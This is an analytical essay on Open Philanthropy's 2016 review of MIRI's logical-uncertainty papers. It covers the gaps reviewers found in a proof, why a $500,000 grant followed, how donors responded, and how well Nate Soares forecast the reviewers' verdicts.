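The first external reviewer concluded that the proofs, as written, did not establish the results, but suspected that considerable effort could repair them. The main problem was in Lemma 7 (Lemma 1 in the corrected version), according to which the worst-case score of a Bayes-optimal expert stays within some limit forever. EvOp depends on this because it rejects an expert whose score grows without limit.

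To prove the lemma, Garrabrant and colleagues treated the running difference between two experts' losses as something like a random walk. Part of each step has an average of zero, given what the learner knows at that point, and an inequality then shows that the walk is unlikely to go far in the wrong direction. The reviewer had three objections:

- The variables for what the learner knows depended on the total length of the series of comparisons, and that length depends on future observations. The variables might therefore reveal something about the future, in which case the average need not be zero.
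- The inequality works for a threshold fixed in advance, but the threshold in the proof depended on a random number of comparisons. In the reviewer's extreme case, the threshold is wherever the walk ends up. The walk then reaches it with certainty, although the inequality gives a probability below 1.
- Garrabrant and colleagues had not proved that their variables formed a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one.

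Lemma 8 had similar problems because its proof used the same variables.

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote an errata note confirming that the variables depend only on earlier observations and form a Markov chain, and MIRI added the clarifications to the public version in September 2016. A footnote there describes one definition as "somewhat ill-defined" and gives a more precise one. The corrected proof also treats each possible number of comparisons separately and adds up the probabilities, as the reviewer had suggested. The write-up isn't entirely tidy, because one inequality still contains the random number.

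The reviewer found gaps in the argument but did not claim that the theorem was false, and the theorem still held after the corrections. None of the other published reviews of the paper identified these gaps. The second external reviewer complained only in general terms about hand-waving, and the adviser thought the technical quality was reasonable. If Open Philanthropy had chosen a different specialist, it might not have heard about the problem.

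### Two estimates of the same work

The external reviewers also disagreed about earlier research on unbounded delays. The second knew of no other paper on the subject. The first listed nine works on delayed feedback and related problems, and said the results of at least two already allowed delays to grow without limit. One of these was *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* (Quanrud and Khashabi, 2015), which proved that the regret of some standard methods grows no faster than the square root of the sum of all the delays.

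If the delay at step t is about the square root of t, the delays sum to roughly T^1.5 after T steps. Regret then grows no faster than about T^0.75, and the average still falls to zero. But if the delay is t itself, the sum is about half of T². Its square root is about 0.7T, so the average regret may never fall. Each reviewer was partly right, because Quanrud and Khashabi's theorem covers delays that grow slowly but gives no useful guarantee for the coins or the exp(n) example. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Quanrud and Khashabi in the corrected version, but they still say another work on the list assumes bounded delays, which the first reviewer had said was wrong.

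The first reviewer also asked why the paper did not use the simplest standard method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives exponentially less weight to experts with larger losses. Soares replied that the coin example was designed to defeat it. When a long run of heads ends, the gambler who bets on heads has the smallest total loss, so the method gives that gambler nearly all the weight just before an unrelated coin is tossed. Giving later predictions less weight would solve the problem for this series of coins, but not for one in which the runs lengthen much faster. Soares was right about this, and the paper had already explained most of it.

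The reviewers gave very different estimates of how difficult the main results were. The first thought that a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor who knew the field would need a couple of weeks to replicate them, and a month or two to write a formally correct argument. The second thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the results in a day or two. The disagreement is even larger than the difference in times, because an expert should be faster than a student.

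The two reviewers may have been estimating different things. The second reviewer based the estimate on showing that an algorithm finishes in finite time, which is easy. The main theorem is about whether the predictions approach the best possible ones, which is harder to prove. The first reviewer's longer estimate is more believable because that reviewer had read the proof closely enough to find its gaps, and so had a better idea of what a correct version would require. Even so, Soares agreed with nearly everything in the second review, including that the algorithm was fairly easy to come up with.

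The more damaging criticism was about the assumptions. EvOp works only if one of the experts already predicts long computations as well as anyone could. The adviser thought that, given this assumption, it was obvious at a high level that a learner could generalise from short computations to long ones. The first external reviewer also found it "intriguing if not self-defeating" to allow unlimited computing power in a theory about limited computing power. Soares said the paper was less trivial than that reviewer had recognised, but he did not claim it was a large result.

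The adviser thought somebody should be working on logical uncertainty, but rated this paper "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" because they saw too little technical contribution in it. They listed other work that they thought did more for the problem, including papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of Open Philanthropy's four advisers, but warned that the list was very biased.

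### One to three years of a graduate student's work

Open Philanthropy described the four reviews of Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* only as "very mixed". Soares had expected most readers to give up on the rough draft, and those who understood it to think it was "onto something pretty neat". If he was right, the reviewers may have disagreed more about the draft's readability than its mathematics, but outsiders can't check this because the reviews are unpublished.

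Open Philanthropy considered the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper as a notable exception. It also asked its technical advisers how productive the work was as a whole, and summarised the conversation by comparing the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

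The external reviews provide little support for a figure this specific:

| Submission | External estimates of the effort needed |
|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Well under a year for the implementation, by one of about 20 qualified people |
| *Inductive Coherence* | None: one reviewer left the question blank and the other could not judge |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | A day or two for a graduate student; or a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two for a correct write-up |
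| *Optimal Predictors* | Not published |
| Logical induction | No external review |

These estimates can't be added up to get one to three years, because they are for different kinds of people and mostly concern how long it would take to reproduce a result, which is easier than thinking of it. The one-to-three-year figure came from the advisers, but the two who read the HOL paper had said they lacked the expertise to judge it technically, and only Christiano had heard the presentation on logical induction. It isn't clear how much the logical induction result counted towards the total.

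The HOL paper fits the comparison badly. Its external reviewer thought that very few students anywhere had the skills for it, so an ordinary graduate student could not have produced it, however long they had, without first learning those skills. The paper is also weak evidence of what MIRI's next employee would achieve. Soares said that MIRI had chosen it mainly for the contributions of Kumar, a MIRI research associate who worked not at MIRI but at the University of Cambridge.

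The figure also does not measure MIRI's productivity. The reviewers saw only a selection of MIRI's work, and seven people wrote the four papers in it. A donor who wanted to know what MIRI produced for its money would have had to count the rest of its research and find out how much time these seven had spent on it.

The less precise verdict, that the work was unimpressive, has better support for Garrabrant's two papers. None of their six published reviews was enthusiastic, and Soares didn't think either paper was very compelling by itself. The word "unsupervised" also fits the reviewers' findings. Garrabrant and colleagues had overlooked relevant papers, invented notation where the field already had some, and left gaps in a proof, which one specialist found and suggested how to fix. Soares admitted that they were not "natives to this subfield". A good supervisor would have caught most of these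 faults before the papers went out for review, but could not have made the results matter more to AI safety.

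## Why a sceptical review was followed by a grant

After the review, Open Philanthropy doubted both the progress and the relevance of Agent Foundations, though it was less confident in its doubts about relevance. It still recommended a $500,000 grant in August 2016. Good Ventures supplied the money and listed the grant as *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, so MIRI could spend it as it wished. MIRI announced that the money would go towards both of its research agendas, including Agent Foundations.

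### The grant MIRI did not get

The largest grant Open Philanthropy considered was about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. With that much money, MIRI would have stopped prioritising fundraising and hired core staff as fast as it could. Open Philanthropy decided against it mainly because it had reservations about MIRI's Agent Foundations research. Its advisers strongly agreed that this research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

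The full option would have cost $3 million over two years. MIRI got $500,000 for one year and a strong chance of another $500,000 the next, or about $1 million over two years. If good reviews would have brought in the full amount, MIRI lost about $2 million and the chance to hire four to six researchers because of the bad ones.

The reviews probably explain no more than that, because Open Philanthropy had other reservations. It thought MIRI often communicated undiplomatically, and that this had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of AI risk, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being linked to MIRI. It mentioned unprofessional behaviour by MIRI's staff. It also worried that they had very little practical experience of machine learning, except for Jessica Taylor, a recent hire. These concerns would have counted against a very large grant even if the reviewers had loved the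 papers.

### Reasons for giving anything

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for making a grant had little to do with the five submissions, and it could have listed many of those reasons before the review began.

One reason Open Philanthropy made the grant was that it doubted its own assessment of MIRI's research. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and qualified reviewers had been hard to find. If Open Philanthropy had underestimated the research, a grant would support valuable work that traditional funders were unlikely to pay for. This argument is reasonable, but a funder could use it to justify paying for almost any research that is too obscure to evaluate. Open Philanthropy limited the argument's scope by pointing out how few people worked full-time on AI risk, and by making longer-term support depend on a clearer case.

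Open Philanthropy also wanted more technical researchers to think about AI risk, and it guessed that MIRI generally didn't draw them away from more useful work, such as jobs at the top AI laboratories. MIRI would also make the field more varied, because its researchers thought catastrophic accidents were more likely than most others did and were pessimistic about making safety measures robust. Open Philanthropy thought some people should be looking for ways the standard approaches could fail. This second reason holds even if the reviewers were right about the papers, because it depends on how MIRI's staff approached the problem and not on what they had proved.

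Another reason was MIRI's early work on what Open Philanthropy called the value alignment problem. Open Philanthropy knew of detailed public writing by MIRI on the problem from as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention to it. Its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this early work. This is the only reason for the grant on which Open Philanthropy reported a consensus.

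Open Philanthropy also took this history as evidence that MIRI might again do good in ways that were hard to predict. MIRI had also given substantial early support to the Center for Applied Rationality and to SPARC, an education programme, and Open Philanthropy later funded both. But MIRI's early contribution to alignment came mostly from writing and persuasion, and success at those is fairly weak evidence that it would succeed at mathematics, which the grant would mainly fund.

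Finally, Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate MIRI for its time. GiveWell sometimes gave "participation grants" to charities it examined, and MIRI had put in several times as much work as those charities usually did. Open Philanthropy didn't say how much of the $500,000 was for this, only that compensation alone would not have justified the whole sum. Paying for participation is sensible whatever the verdict, because without payment a charity that expects a bad review has little reason to cooperate. Open Philanthropy also expected to ask for much more of MIRI's time in future.

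Dewey later gave his own ranking of the main reasons for funding MIRI, in suggestions for individual donors that Open Philanthropy published in late 2016. His first reason was that MIRI was ready to use more money and worked specifically on AI risk, which the grant page had listed under "other considerations". The rest, in order, were intellectual diversity, uncertainty about the assessment, MIRI's record of unexpected benefits, and the chance that its research would improve. He left out the payment for MIRI's time, which was unlikely to persuade other donors.

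### A sum chosen as a signal

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount from $0 to $1.5 million a year, and it chose $500,000 a year as the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". The amount was meant to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. It was also close to what Open Philanthropy expected to recommend for its stronger, but not its strongest, academic grantees in the field. Open Philanthropy added that this did not mean it rated MIRI's research as highly as theirs, because much of MIRI's value lay outside its research.

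Dewey called the size of the grant "fairly arbitrary". The reviewers had commented at length on definitions, proofs and relevance, but their comments gave no basis for choosing between $300,000 and $800,000.

The people involved also disagreed about the amount. Beckstead tended to favour larger grants to organisations like MIRI than Open Philanthropy's other decision-makers did. Christiano and Carl Shulman, a researcher whose judgment Beckstead trusted, argued to him that this grant should have been larger. Beckstead noted that both had connections to MIRI. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI's work, and he expected them to say less in public.

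The size of the grant was an ambiguous signal. $500,000 could look like a rebuff to someone who knew that Open Philanthropy had considered $1.5 million, or like a triumph to someone who knew only that it was the largest grant MIRI had ever received. MIRI told its supporters that the grant was its largest yet but not a full endorsement. Open Philanthropy's long explanation probably made its attitude clearer than the amount did, at least to people who read it.

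### Conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after a year. It thought most of its open questions would take longer than that to answer, and that recurring support would help MIRI plan. It expected to do a more thorough reassessment after two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need at least one of the following:

- a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of the research it had reviewed
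- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- new benefits of some other kind.

These conditions were loose, especially the third, and mostly about relevance. A better theorem on logical uncertainty would have met the first condition only if it also made the case for the agenda stronger or easier to judge. Elsewhere on the grant page, however, Open Philanthropy said it would probably increase its support if a strong argument emerged for both the relevance and the technical quality of MIRI's work.

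Dewey expected another grant of the same size in 2017 and an increase or decrease in 2018. Open Philanthropy instead changed the amount in 2017, when it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

### What other donors did

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a third of what it might have given, which left much of the decision about MIRI's growth to other people. This fitted its general approach. It explained in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* that it did not want to be known for always filling a strong charity's whole funding gap, because other donors would then have an incentive to avoid the causes it was interested in. But a partial grant can also discourage other donors. If they had cut their gifts to MIRI by a total of $500,000, the size of the grant, MIRI would have been no better off.

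MIRI's growth plans assumed that its other supporters would keep giving as before. Its autumn fundraiser ran from 16 September to 31 October 2016, with a basic target of $750,000. With four days left, it had raised about $384,000. Many donors gave at the end, and MIRI (2016) put the final total at $589,248 from 251 donors. This was its second-largest fundraiser, but it fell about $160,000 short of the target. Later gifts made up the difference by 22 December.

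MIRI's best guess, in its *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), was that more donors than expected were waiting until the end of the year. It had previously run separate summer and winter fundraisers, and this was its first year with a single one in the autumn. The result looked much like that of a recent summer fundraiser. MIRI also considered that support might be declining significantly. During the fundraiser, it had mentioned that a few regular donors were giving less than usual.

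If support was declining, Open Philanthropy could have caused it in two ways. Donors might understandably have become less enthusiastic after reading criticism from a respected funder that had studied MIRI's research at length. Or they might have seen the $500,000 grant and decided that MIRI no longer needed their money. Soares worried about the second possibility, and that donors might think Open Philanthropy wanted them to give less.

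A donor writing in *The AI Safety Landscape* (2016) offered an explanation that did not involve the review. The donor wrote that MIRI had once benefited from a perceived divide between people worried about AI and people building it. By 2016 mainstream researchers were taking up AI safety and a lot of money was going to other safety organisations, so MIRI's supporters may have felt less need to rally round it. The donor made a modest gift, their first since 2009, partly because they disliked charities being rewarded for having enemies.

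MIRI's income for the whole year gives a better picture than the fundraiser alone:

| | Without Open Philanthropy's grant | With the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 income | $1.58 million | – |
| MIRI's forecast for 2016 | $1.6–2 million | $2.1–2.5 million |
| Received by 11 November 2016 | $1.23 million | $1.73 million |
| Received in all of 2016 | $1.79 million | $2.29 million |

MIRI received about $430,000 in December, more than in December 2014 or December 2015, when it had run winter fundraisers. It thought its data suggested that existing donors had waited to give, not that a group of new donors had arrived at the last moment.

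These figures make it very unlikely that other donors cut their gifts by anything like the full $500,000. Excluding the grant, MIRI's 2016 income was still 13% higher than in 2015 and near the middle of its forecast. But the totals could easily hide a smaller cut. The forecast range was $400,000 wide, and it isn't clear whether it included Blake Borgeson's gift of $300,000. Excluding both the grant and Borgeson's gift, 2016 income was about $1.49 million, slightly below the 2015 total, but that total may also have included large gifts.

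It is even harder to tell why any particular donor held back. Open Philanthropy published its criticism together with its explanation of the grant, so donors learned about both at about the same time, and either could have led them to give less. MIRI had changed its fundraising calendar that same autumn. The recovery in December doesn't settle the matter either, because it fits all of these explanations:

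- Donors who normally give in December would have given then anyway.
- Donors who thought MIRI had enough money could have changed their minds when they heard about the shortfall.
- Donors who were put off by the criticism could have been reassured by Dewey and Beckstead, who both suggested MIRI to individual donors late that year. Dewey specifically advised them not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive evidence.

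MIRI could have learned more by asking the donors who gave less, or stopped giving, why they had done so.

Some donors publicly explained why they gave. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, had read the review and decided to support MIRI for the first time. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), he partly agreed with Open Philanthropy and did not fully endorse MIRI's work. But he thought the judgment on its progress was quite unfair, and he called the comparison with an unsupervised graduate student "bemusingly unfair". He thought much of the achievement lay in stating the problems technically, after which some of the solutions might not be hard.

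The field had changed much more than his opinion of MIRI's approach, which had shifted only a little. A few years earlier he had thought it more urgent to interest mainstream AI researchers in safety, which MIRI's work was not well designed to do. By late 2016 others were doing that: Google DeepMind and OpenAI were building safety teams, and Open Philanthropy had given more than $5 million to set up a research centre at Berkeley. MIRI's approach was becoming a smaller part of the field, so he thought it was worth adding to.

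The missed target also counted in MIRI's favour. Cotton-Barratt believed that most safety research was short of people, not money, whereas MIRI had candidates it could not afford to try out. He guessed, though he was very unsure of the number, that this made MIRI 5 to 20 times as attractive a place to send money as to send researchers, relative to other technical safety work. He also considered whether withholding money might push MIRI to change direction, but he preferred to donate and tell MIRI about his concerns.

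Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, replied that he had donated that year too. He worked at Open Philanthropy by then but had played no part in its grant decision. He found his reasons strikingly similar to Cotton-Barratt's, including his reaction to Open Philanthropy's write-up.

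## MIRI's forecasts and the dispute over what the reviews showed

MIRI doubted that the reviews would measure what mattered before Cotton-Barratt did. It told Open Philanthropy in advance that its work was unlikely to impress the reviewers, and that this would probably be true whether or not it had made substantial progress. Soares also gave probabilities for what the reviewers would say, so readers can check how well he understood his critics.

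### The forecasts

Beckstead had asked MIRI to divide its probability among four verdicts: "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, later published his answers, including his warning at the time that he had not thought very hard about them. These are his forecasts for the external reviewers:

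| Submission | Bad | Meh | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Each row adds up to 100%, so he left nothing for "I don't know what this is".

He expected the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* to resemble reviews from IJCAI, a large AI conference. Most reviewers would find the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but they wouldn't be able to tell whether the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or where anyone would use it. A few might love it, perhaps because they had tried to prove something similar, and a few might hate it over a pet peeve such as a missing citation.

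He thought *Asymptotic Convergence* would put off more people, because MIRI's problem didn't really fit the framework of online learning. He expected reviewers to ask why the paper ignored that field's usual simplifications. He predicted that most would not understand the reflection paper, and that some would dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel.

Soares was more hopeful about Open Philanthropy's advisers, at least when they judged progress on MIRI's own agenda. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 45% chance of a "good" rating from them for progress, and the reflection paper 50%. He put the chances of a "good" rating for importance to AI risk at only 20% and 15%.

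### How well he did

Open Philanthropy published five external reviews. Nobody at Open Philanthropy or MIRI sorted them into Soares's categories, so the coding here is the author's own:

- Both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* are "meh". The reviewers found no mistakes in the mathematics but weren't excited by it.
- Both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* are "bad". One reviewer found gaps in the proofs, and the other thought the paper added very little to existing knowledge.
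- The review of the reflection paper is "good".

If the reviews are independent, Soares's forecasts gave this exact set of verdicts a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.10, or about 0.0044. Any particular set of five verdicts is improbable, so this number means little without a comparison. Someone who knew nothing and gave each verdict a one-in-three chance would have given the same set a probability of about 0.0041. By this measure, Soares's knowledge of his own papers gave him almost no advantage. The Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the probabilities and is lower for better forecasts, gives a similar result, with 0.657 for Soares and 0.667 for even thirds.

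The comparison is sensitive to the coding:

| Coding | Joint probability | Multiple of even thirds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.0044 | 1.1 |
| One *Inductive Coherence* review becomes "bad" | 0.0015 | 0.4 |
| One *Asymptotic Convergence* review becomes "meh" | 0.0072 | 1.7 |
| The reflection review becomes "meh" | 0.0287 | 7.0 |

The first two changes are defensible. The first reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave five reasons for thinking its model was not very useful, which could count as "bad". The first reviewer of *Asymptotic Convergence* thought its results were new and its proofs probably repairable, which could count as "meh". The third change would be hard to defend, because the reviewer called the reflection paper an important milestone, but it shows how much of Soares's poor score comes from that one review. On the other four reviews, he did about 3.6 times as well as even thirds.

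Treating the reviews as independent also makes Soares's forecasts look better than they should, because two people reading the same paper will tend to react to the same strengths and faults. If each pair of matching verdicts counts as a single result, the joint probability under his forecasts is 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.10, or 0.021, compared with 0.037 under a one-third chance for each possible verdict.

Soares predicted the reviewers' overall enthusiasm more accurately. His percentages imply that five such reviews would contain, on average, 1.4 verdicts of "bad", 3.0 of "meh" and 0.7 of "good". The actual reviews were coded as two "bad", two "meh" and one "good". This fits MIRI's statement that the reviews were mostly in line with its predictions, which it said it had made with low confidence. Some of his descriptions were also accurate. The adviser who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* asked why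 it did not use standard methods, and Soares said this was exactly the response he had in mind.

Soares's clearest mistake was his forecast about technical errors. He wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and he expected any claims of such flaws to be mainly about the reflection paper. Reviewers instead found gaps in *Asymptotic Convergence*. Its authors were able to repair them, so the prediction did not fail completely. But Soares was a co-author of that paper and should have known more about its proofs than any reviewer.

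### The argument that bad reviews are weak evidence

The grant page by Open Philanthropy includes MIRI's prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed either way. Soares's comments on the reviews supply most of the reasoning behind it. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. The value of MIRI's results lies mainly in which problems it chose and how it stated them, and much less in the difficulty of the proofs.
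2. The reasons for those choices are partly mathematical intuitions, which are very hard to convey on paper.
3. Conveying them takes long conversations, for which reviewers have no time.
4. Reviewers will therefore probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI has made progress.
5. A verdict that is about as likely either way says little about whether there was progress.

The fifth step follows from probability theory alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and a reviewer would be unimpressed with probability 0.8 if the progress is real and 0.9 if it isn't. After one unimpressed review, the probability of progress is 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 47%, so the donor has hardly any reason to change their mind. If real progress would leave a reviewer unimpressed with probability only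 0.4, the result is about 31%.

The invented numbers also determine how much a favourable review should count:

| Chance that a reviewer is unimpressed (invented) | After one unimpressed review | After one impressed review | After four unimpressed and one impressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 with progress, 0.9 without | 47% | 67% | 56% |
| 0.4 with progress, 0.9 without | 31% | 86% | 19% |

With the numbers more favorable to MIRI, a bad review lowers the probability by 3 points and a good one raises it by 17. Four unimpressed reviewers and one impressed reviewer, which fairly describes the public external reviews, would then leave the donor slightly more optimistic. With the other numbers, the donor would become much more pessimistic. The last column treats the five reviews as independent evidence about a single question, which overstates the strength of the evidence. If four reviewers are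 unimpressed because they all lack the same explanation, the fourth review adds much less than the first.

The dispute therefore depends on how often such reviewers would be unimpressed by papers that contain progress, and how often they would be unimpressed by papers that don't. Soares's forecasts help only with the first probability. He believed that the work was progress, and for the three published papers he put the chance of a verdict short of "good" at between 80% and 92%, close to the invented 0.8. Nobody estimated the second probability. Without it, an accurate forecast of bad reviews can't show that the reviews are uninformative, since an author who knows that a paper is weak could make the same forecast.

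Beckstead could have asked for two sets of forecasts, one assuming the work was valuable and one assuming it wasn't. He could also have sent the reviewers a few older papers from a similarly unfamiliar field, some of which had since proved valuable and some of which hadn't. If the reviewers had been equally unenthusiastic about both, MIRI's argument would have been much stronger.

### Comparing the argument with the reviews

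When Soares said that the value was in the choice of problem, he was thinking of *Asymptotic Convergence*. The proof took less than a week, and he thought the impressive part was what Garrabrant had noticed beforehand. AIXI, the mathematical ideal of an agent, has a deep defect when it reasons about itself. Garrabrant saw that the two papers' methods, respecting logical relations and learning from observed frequencies, might each fix part of this defect, but that the simplest versions of the two methods conflict.

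This conflict is the result MIRI actually valued, but neither paper contains it on its own. Soares had told Beckstead that Scott Aaronson, a well-known theoretical computer scientist, or someone of similar calibre would probably be at least a little excited after seeing both papers together. But Open Philanthropy collected separate reviews of each. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* had read about the conflict on MIRI's blog and could imagine it leading to something more exciting, though was not very optimistic. This gives some support to Soares's view that the reviewers saw the work from a bad angle.

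It is less clear that the reviewers looked only at the difficulty of the proofs, as Cotton-Barratt had assumed when he objected to the comparison with a graduate student. He cared about whether MIRI was building a good theory, and he thought Open Philanthropy had measured how impressive its theorems were. Steinhardt replied that he and at least some of the other reviewers also cared a lot about theory-building. He pointed to two external reviews, in which one reviewer had asked why the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones and another had asked whether the setting of *Asymptotic Convergence* was a sensible model of the problem it was meant to represent.

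Cotton-Barratt accepted the correction. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how to treat poor communication. MIRI might be building a useful theory and explaining it badly, or it might not be building anything useful. He gave MIRI the benefit of the doubt, whereas Open Philanthropy suspected that if MIRI couldn't express the value of its work clearly, the work might not have much value. Cotton-Barratt had named better explanations as one of the ways MIRI was improving.

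The reviewer's objection to *Asymptotic Convergence* is a good test of whether more explanation would have helped. The reviewer quoted the account of the paper's contribution on MIRI's website but still thought the model was wrong, arguing that a learner that had to predict several types of computation should also receive some information about which type it was facing. Soares wasn't sure he understood the objection. He explained that MIRI imagined a learner that watched every possible program run and tried to predict later results from earlier ones. As each program finished, the learner would see its number, stopping time and output. That answers part of the objection, and the reviewer apparently hadn't known it. A short exchange of letters might have cleared this up, which suggests that context was missing but not always hard to supply.

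The fourth step is too strong as a claim about all of MIRI's work, since the external reviewer of the reflection paper was impressed without talking to its authors. Soares believed that the paper left out the AI motivation entirely, so a shared view of AI risk can't explain the reviewer's enthusiasm either. MIRI's argument can support its judgment of what is important, but it doesn't answer criticisms that don't depend on context, such as the gaps in the proof of Lemma 7. A reviewer could find those gaps without knowing MIRI's goals, and sharing the goals would be no reason to overlook them.

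### Yudkowsky on ideas that look obvious afterwards

In an email, Yudkowsky gave a further reason for expecting reviewers to undervalue good work. He thought progress in AI safety mostly consisted of thinking more clearly about a problem, which often required little difficult mathematics. Open Philanthropy received excerpts from the email before the review began.

His example was an AI's off switch. A person at the first stage jokes that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch. A person at the next stage realises that nobody yet knows how to design an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch, a problem researchers call utility indifference. Stuart Armstrong made an early proposal, and Yudkowsky and Fallenstein saw that it didn't work at all. Yudkowsky still counted this as a lot of progress, because people who knew about the proposal would understand the danger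 and know they had to fix Armstrong's solution before going ahead. Later stages would bring a solution on paper, for a machine with unlimited computing power, and then a version that worked with real machine learning.

Yudkowsky expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. Any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He compared this with causal models, where the core idea is simple but Judea Pearl had many complicated things to prove about it. If one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took that as a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it didn't yet understand.

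This is a reasonable warning about hindsight, since an idea that takes ten minutes to follow can take years to find. But trivial ideas also look obvious to outsiders, and there are many more of them, so looking obvious is no evidence that an idea is either good or trivial. Yudkowsky's view also makes it awkward for MIRI to take credit for the reflection paper, since the paper's technical difficulty was a large part of what impressed the reviewers.

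### What could still count against MIRI

A defender of MIRI who combined these arguments could explain away almost any verdict. The defender could say that an easy result might have the simple core Yudkowsky described, that a hard one was an early attempt at a confusing subject, and that an unimpressed expert had needed more conversation. If a long conversation also failed to persuade the expert, the defender could say that MIRI had explained itself badly. Each excuse may be true in a given case, but together they leave a reviewer no way to show that the research is poor.

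Soares went less far, calling the criticisms generally reasonable and saying that he either agreed with them or thought the disagreement needed a longer discussion. He expected outsiders to be able to judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively as it built a record of solving, or failing to solve, its chosen problems. He had set at least one dated target, a "fully naturalized AIXI" (a theory of an ideal agent that is part of the world it reasons about) by 2020, which he called very ambitious. Yudkowsky's account suggests another check. If MIRI's main contribution is making open problems visible, other researchers should start working on those problems and stop repeating the early mistakes.

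MIRI pointed to logical induction as evidence that was already available. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had led directly to it, so MIRI was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers were important steps. MIRI suggested that if the reviewers had missed this, its own exposition of the two papers might be weak, or their importance might be hard to judge from the papers alone. Logical induction does show that the earlier work led to a further result, which reviewers of the two papers could not have known, but it is much weaker evidence about AI risk.

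All of these checks would take time, and Open Philanthropy had to decide on a grant in 2016. It said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews apart from talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers, which it was already doing.

### Gregory Lewis's objections

During MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraiser, Gregory Lewis returned to a complaint he had made more than four years earlier, that MIRI lacked tangible accomplishments. He thought some of Open Philanthropy's remarks were harsh, including the comparison with a graduate student, because the reviewers had seen only a selection of papers. He could also accept MIRI's unusual approach, since AI risk was obscure enough to justify trying several approaches. He was more worried that the work itself seemed unimpressive.

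Lewis doubted that the explanation was "inferential distance", the number of unfamiliar steps a listener must take before a conclusion makes sense. Academics had reviewed the papers, some of the people involved in the assessment had previously worked with MIRI, and Dewey had spent over 100 hours on the agenda without being convinced. Lewis struggled to imagine a fairer hearing. He wrote that blaming a lack of understanding after all that made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought it more likely that MIRI was working on the wrong problems or, worse, not doing much good research. MIRI also had few other signs of quality, such as academic endorsements and collaborations, for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year.

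Soares replied that the gap was only moderately surprising. MIRI had thought about these problems for over a decade, and it deliberately chose ones that universities and companies were likely to neglect. He hadn't expected to agree closely with Amodei, Olah or Steinhardt, because MIRI had talked little with them about its reasoning. The size of the gap with Dewey did surprise him, since Dewey knew the field well and had worked with MIRI before.

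Lewis also objected to the choice of papers. MIRI had published little, and he thought it was obvious that the review would test technical quality, so he would have sent the best papers by academic standards. Soares answered that Beckstead had asked for MIRI's most important results, and that some of the papers behind them then went into an external review that they probably weren't well suited to. MIRI also had few papers to choose from, having released only ten directly related to its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016.

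Soares said that if he had wanted to impress, he might have replaced Garrabrant's two papers with two others. One was Andrew Critch's paper on how programs that are not identical can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable. The other was the grain-of-truth paper, which Open Philanthropy had left out because it didn't meet other criteria. According to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, it was the only paper MIRI sent that was written with academic publication in mind. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a leading venue, had accepted it.

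Soares had estimated at least a 40% chance that an external reviewer would rate the grain-of-truth paper "good", at least twice his figure for *Inductive Coherence*. At 40%, two independent reviewers would have given a 64% chance of at least one favourable review. Leaving the paper out made the sample look worse than MIRI's best work and removed the most useful test of whether MIRI could impress outsiders when it tried. But including it would not have improved the other papers or settled whether any of them mattered for AI safety.

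Soares also thought Open Philanthropy had misunderstood his warnings. He had meant that the papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical output, and that even the advisers would need to discuss them with MIRI. He believed Open Philanthropy thought he meant that only the external reviews would be uninformative. MIRI was then surprised when the grant decision gave significant weight to the advisers' reviews, a reaction Open Philanthropy had not expected.

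The email Soares published makes this misunderstanding plausible. Soares answered Beckstead's questions with detailed predictions, but the published text contains no clear warning to discount the reviews and no suggestion for replacing them. His forecasts of progress were also much higher for the advisers than for the academics, which a reader could easily take to mean that the advisers' opinions would be worth more. He expected an afternoon's conversation about the reflection paper to raise the advisers' opinion of its importance only "a bit, but not a ton".

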